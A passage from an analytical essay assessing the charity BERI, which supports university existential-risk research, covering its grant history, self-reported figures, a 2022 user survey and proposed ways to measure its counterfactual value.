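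Few people have tried to replace the series. *GiveWell for AI Safety*, a post about helping donors compare projects, lists five earlier efforts, and only Larks and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the field organisation by organisation. *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) drew on two rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which BERI helped to start. It lists organisations that Mowshowitz thinks are doing good work, with a higher bar for entry than the year before, so a charity's absence would be weak evidence against it. No known public review since 2021 examines BERI as closely as Larks did.

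Charity Navigator, which rates US charities partly from their tax filings, gave BERI 100% for the 2024 fiscal year on a series of governance checks, covering matters such as audit oversight, loans to officers and record-keeping. A high score is a better sign for BERI than for most charities, because much of what BERI does for its users is paperwork, but it doesn't show that anyone's research improved.

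### Grants for BERI and grants for projects

Open Philanthropy gave BERI $100,000 in general support in November 2022 and another $70,000 in October 2023 so that its university collaboration programme could admit more groups in 2024. BERI decided how to spend the first grant and which groups would benefit from the second, so these grants are the closest Open Philanthropy came in this period to backing BERI itself. Both grants were small. BERI spent $3.4 million in 2022, according to Intellispect, a site that compiles charities' tax data, and the first grant equalled about 3% of that.

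The earmarked grants were much larger. In February 2024 Open Philanthropy gave $713,000 for work on AI risk management frameworks and standards. It also gave $500,000 over two years for stipends, software and computing power for interns at CHAI. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI Summer Fellowships (2022)* lists a June 2022 grant of $400,000 for a Stanford programme that matched students with mentors. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — SERI MATS Program (2022)* lists a further $1,008,127 for the second cohort of MATS, a training programme in AI alignment research. These four grants total about $2.6 million, more than 15 times the other two combined.

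Open Philanthropy evidently wanted the standards work done when it made the $713,000 grant, since it also made a grant for related work to the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at Berkeley. If BERI had not existed, Open Philanthropy could have looked for another charity to employ the people. The grant therefore shows that it trusted BERI to pay staff and account for the money. It would hardly have kept using BERI for sums of this size if it had found BERI slow or careless. But Open Philanthropy could have made the grant while thinking BERI merely adequate, provided that it thought highly of the project.

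Open Philanthropy's public notices offer even less reasoning than its 2017 and 2019 write-ups. The notices for general support, the standards work and the interns give a purpose and mention an earlier grant, but don't assess what that grant achieved. Open Philanthropy could have added a line to the 2022 notice on how the new collaborations it helped fund in 2020 turned out.

In 2025 Open Philanthropy twice funded the same work through grants to both a university and BERI. It supported Anca Dragan's InterACT lab with $59,400 through BERI in January and $775,000 directly to the university in February, according to its *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab* (2025). For a summer research fellowship in Chicago, Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)* gives a total of $380,800 for the two grants, including $244,728 for the university, which leaves about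 $136,000 for BERI.

BERI's share was about 7% in one case and 36% in the other. Both times, Open Philanthropy sent most of the money through the university and the rest through BERI, presumably for things the university would have handled badly. This fits the narrower case for BERI, that it is useful for some purchases and unnecessary for others, but Open Philanthropy did not explain either split. It said the Chicago money came from a request for work that builds capacity to address AI risk, which explains why it funded the fellowship but not why it used BERI. No 2026 notice giving reasons for funding BERI has been found.

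Other donors named projects too. Grantable, another compiler of tax filings, lists $881,000 from Founders Pledge in 2023 for two of BERI's Berkeley collaborations and a London branch of MATS. It also lists $365,000 from the Future of Life Institute in 2024 for work with CHAI. Grantable counts $19.6 million in grants to BERI from 2020 to 2024. About two-thirds of that came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, with "Public Safety" as the stated purpose every year. The foundation manages giving accounts for individual donors, so the filings don't show who chose BERI or why.

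### BERI's figures about itself

BERI published a good deal about its activities. Its *Transparency* page links to annual reports for 2020 to 2023 and several years of audited accounts, and names the donors who agreed to be listed. According to BERI (2024), the 2020 and 2021 reports ended with predictions about the following year's activities, and BERI also published goals for 2024. This is a good habit because readers can later check the predictions and goals against what happened. But a correct prediction that BERI would take on ten new groups does not show that any of them did better research.

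BERI grew during this period. In 2023 it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any previous year, and at the start of 2024 it was working with 37 university groups. By April 2026 it had more than 115 active collaborations in 15 countries. It also announced that it had "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025", but didn't make clear whether it had received or paid out this money.

BERI's core staff grew more slowly, from one person to two during 2023. In April 2026 it was looking for a deputy director who would eventually run the charity, and it compared the job to five or six roles at a larger organisation. Larks's 2020 worry that BERI was close to a one-man operation still partly applied.

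On its home page in 2026, BERI claims more than $33 million in programme spending since 2017, more than 150 groups and projects, and more than 550 people supported. Further down, the page gives the number of groups as "over 115" in one place and "over 105" in another, probably because BERI updated some lines and forgot others. BERI put its administrative and operational support at over $4 million in May 2022 and over $6 million in July 2023. Growth alone is unlikely to explain a rise to $33 million in under three years, so the larger figure probably includes money that BERI passed on to others, as it did with Tallinn's.

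In February 2024 BERI announced on the EA Forum that, after settlement proceedings, it had returned all the money it received from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. The post did not state the amount. FTX's charitable arm, the Future Fund, had given BERI $100,000 by July 2022, according to the forum's page on BERI, though BERI may have received more later. At BERI's 2022 rate of spending, $100,000 would have lasted about 11 days. The only commenter on the post approved of the decision on ethical and strategic grounds.

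### What users reported

The best evidence about BERI's services comes from a survey of its users in January 2022. BERI wrote to 58 people, at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and favoured those it had helped recently. It had helped 47 of the 58 in 2021. Twenty-eight replied, all anonymously.

BERI asked the people it had helped how its support had affected their projects. They reported that 35% of the projects probably would not have happened without BERI, and that 54% would still have happened, but more slowly or with more of their own time or effort. They said BERI had made 1% slower or more difficult. The remaining tenth or so presumably would have gone just as well without BERI.

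These questions are much better than asking whether people were satisfied, because they are directly about counterfactual value. The percentages are still shaky, partly because they treat everyone as having the same number of projects, as BERI admits. If one person had a single project that depended on BERI and another had 20 that did not, the average would be 50%, although only one project in 21 depended on BERI. Also, 30 people didn't reply, and if none of their projects had depended on BERI, the 35% would fall to about 17%. The 1% comes from one respondent who answered 20%; the other 22 people who answered that question said zero.

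Most of the published comments praise BERI's speed and friendliness, and one person doubted that they could have set up their organisation without it. Of the few respondents who complained, one said only that they wanted more of BERI. Another found its advice "generally 90% good" but said they would sometimes have done better to follow their own intuition. A third lost BERI's help after leaving an eligible organisation and had to move their operations elsewhere.

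BERI removed identifying details from the comments and left out one comment that it could not make anonymous. Anonymity probably made people more candid, but it also prevents readers from looking up the projects behind the 35%. In a job advertisement later that year, BERI summed up the results as "people like BERI", which undersells the more interesting part of the survey. There is no known later survey, and BERI now has about eight times as many collaborations as it had at the time of this one.

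### Why the value is hard to measure

If a donor asks what $100,000 for BERI achieves, BERI can show in detail where its effort goes. Elizabeth Cooper wrote in *BERI is Hiring* (2024) that the staff "obsessively" tracked their time. As deputy director, Cooper had spent 35% of the past year on direct support for university groups, 23% on management and administration, and 15% on finance. Two weeks of work produced 80 time entries, the shortest for one minute.

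All of this measures what BERI put in rather than what its support achieved. An hour spent on a reimbursement is recorded the same way whether it rescued a project or spared someone some tedious work. If BERI became half as efficient, its records would show twice as many hours of support for the same work. The $33 million figure has the same weakness.

The donor could ask the users instead, but their satisfaction is as weak a proxy as it was in 2017, because they still get the service free. Hours saved seem more reliable than praise, since a researcher can at least estimate them. But a researcher who avoids ten hours of purchasing might spend them on an important experiment, on teaching or on more paperwork. Even the experiment helps only if it is relevant to existential risk, and BERI has little control over that once it has chosen a group.

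Even when a good paper results, several people and organisations can claim it. If a project worth $150,000 would have collapsed without its funder, its mentor or BERI, each can truthfully say that $150,000 of value depended on them. A donor who added up the three claims would get $450,000, three times the project's value. And since BERI often goes uncredited in papers, the donor might not know to include it.

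The most important unknown is what would have happened without BERI, because nobody can observe it. In an invented example, a professor has money for an engineer, but hiring one through the university would take 60 hours of the professor's time, which is worth $100 an hour. BERI does the hiring instead, at a cost of $4,000, and the resulting project is worth $150,000 to the lab's funders.

| Invented example | Without BERI, the professor does the paperwork | Without BERI, the professor gives up and buys equipment |
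|---|---|---|
| Hours the professor reports saving | 60 | 60 |
| What the lab gets without BERI | The same $150,000 project, at a cost of 60 hours | Equipment worth $90,000 |
| Value added by BERI | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| Value after BERI's $4,000 cost | $2,000 | $56,000 |

The professor reports the same saving in both cases, but BERI's net value is 28 times as high in the second. Even then, BERI can't take credit for the full $150,000, because the lab would have bought something useful with the money.

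If 100 projects divided as they did in BERI's survey, these invented values would give $2.1 million for the 35 that would not have happened without BERI and $324,000 for the 54 that would have been harder. The 35 projects account for almost nine-tenths of the total, and people may easily be wrong about whether they would have given up. If only 17 projects had depended on BERI and the other 18 would merely have been harder, the total would fall by 40%.

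### BERI's reply, and some better tests

BERI's main reply has been that such projects exist. Cooper wrote of "numerous examples of projects that wouldn't have happened without BERI's support", but did not name any in that post. In its 2023 call for applicants, BERI described its services as "difficult or impossible to obtain through normal university channels". "Difficult" and "impossible" correspond roughly to the two columns of the table. Open Philanthropy used the same phrase in its October 2023 notice for the $70,000 grant, so it was probably repeating BERI's description of itself rather than reporting its own finding.

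BERI also has a practical defence, since asking a researcher to estimate the value of a one-minute task would take longer than the task. BERI was right in 2017 to worry about its collaborators' time, but it could leave out small purchases and examine 20 of its largest jobs a year. For each, it could ask what the group had tried before coming to BERI and what the university had said. An email from a university office refusing to hire someone is better evidence than a guess made a year later.

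Measuring what groups would pay for BERI's help would address the problem that the help is free. BERI could charge for some services, but a university that can't easily buy a software subscription may not be able to pay BERI either, and rich groups would pay more than poor ones for help of the same value. It would be better for a funder to offer a group either $10,000 of help through BERI or a larger sum through the university, and see how large the second offer had to be before the group took it. The extra money needed would show how much the group valued BERI's flexibility, with $500 suggesting little value and $10,000 a great deal. The offer would have to be real, since a group gives up nothing when it answers a hypothetical question.

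Repeat use is easier to observe, and BERI's records should already show it. Every request takes a researcher some time, so a group that keeps using BERI probably finds it less trouble than the alternatives. Repeat use is stronger evidence than a kind comment, but it doesn't show whether the service is worth $6,000 or $60,000. Groups also stop using BERI for reasons unrelated to quality, as the respondent who changed organisations did.

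Comparing successful applicants with rejected ones comes closest to showing what happens without BERI. Both wanted the help, so they are more alike than BERI's users and university researchers in general. But BERI tries to pick the better groups, which might do better anyway, so it would be fairer to compare only the groups that narrowly got in with those that narrowly missed. If BERI couldn't choose between two applicants, it could even draw lots. With so few groups, differences in published research would be mostly noise, but BERI could compare how long each group took to hire an assistant or whether it dropped a planned project.

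The $70,000 grant was a chance to do this. It paid for a larger 2024 cohort, so presumably some groups got in only because of the extra money, and the next groups on BERI's list did not get in. A year later, someone could have asked both sets of groups what had become of the plans in their applications, but no such comparison has come to light.
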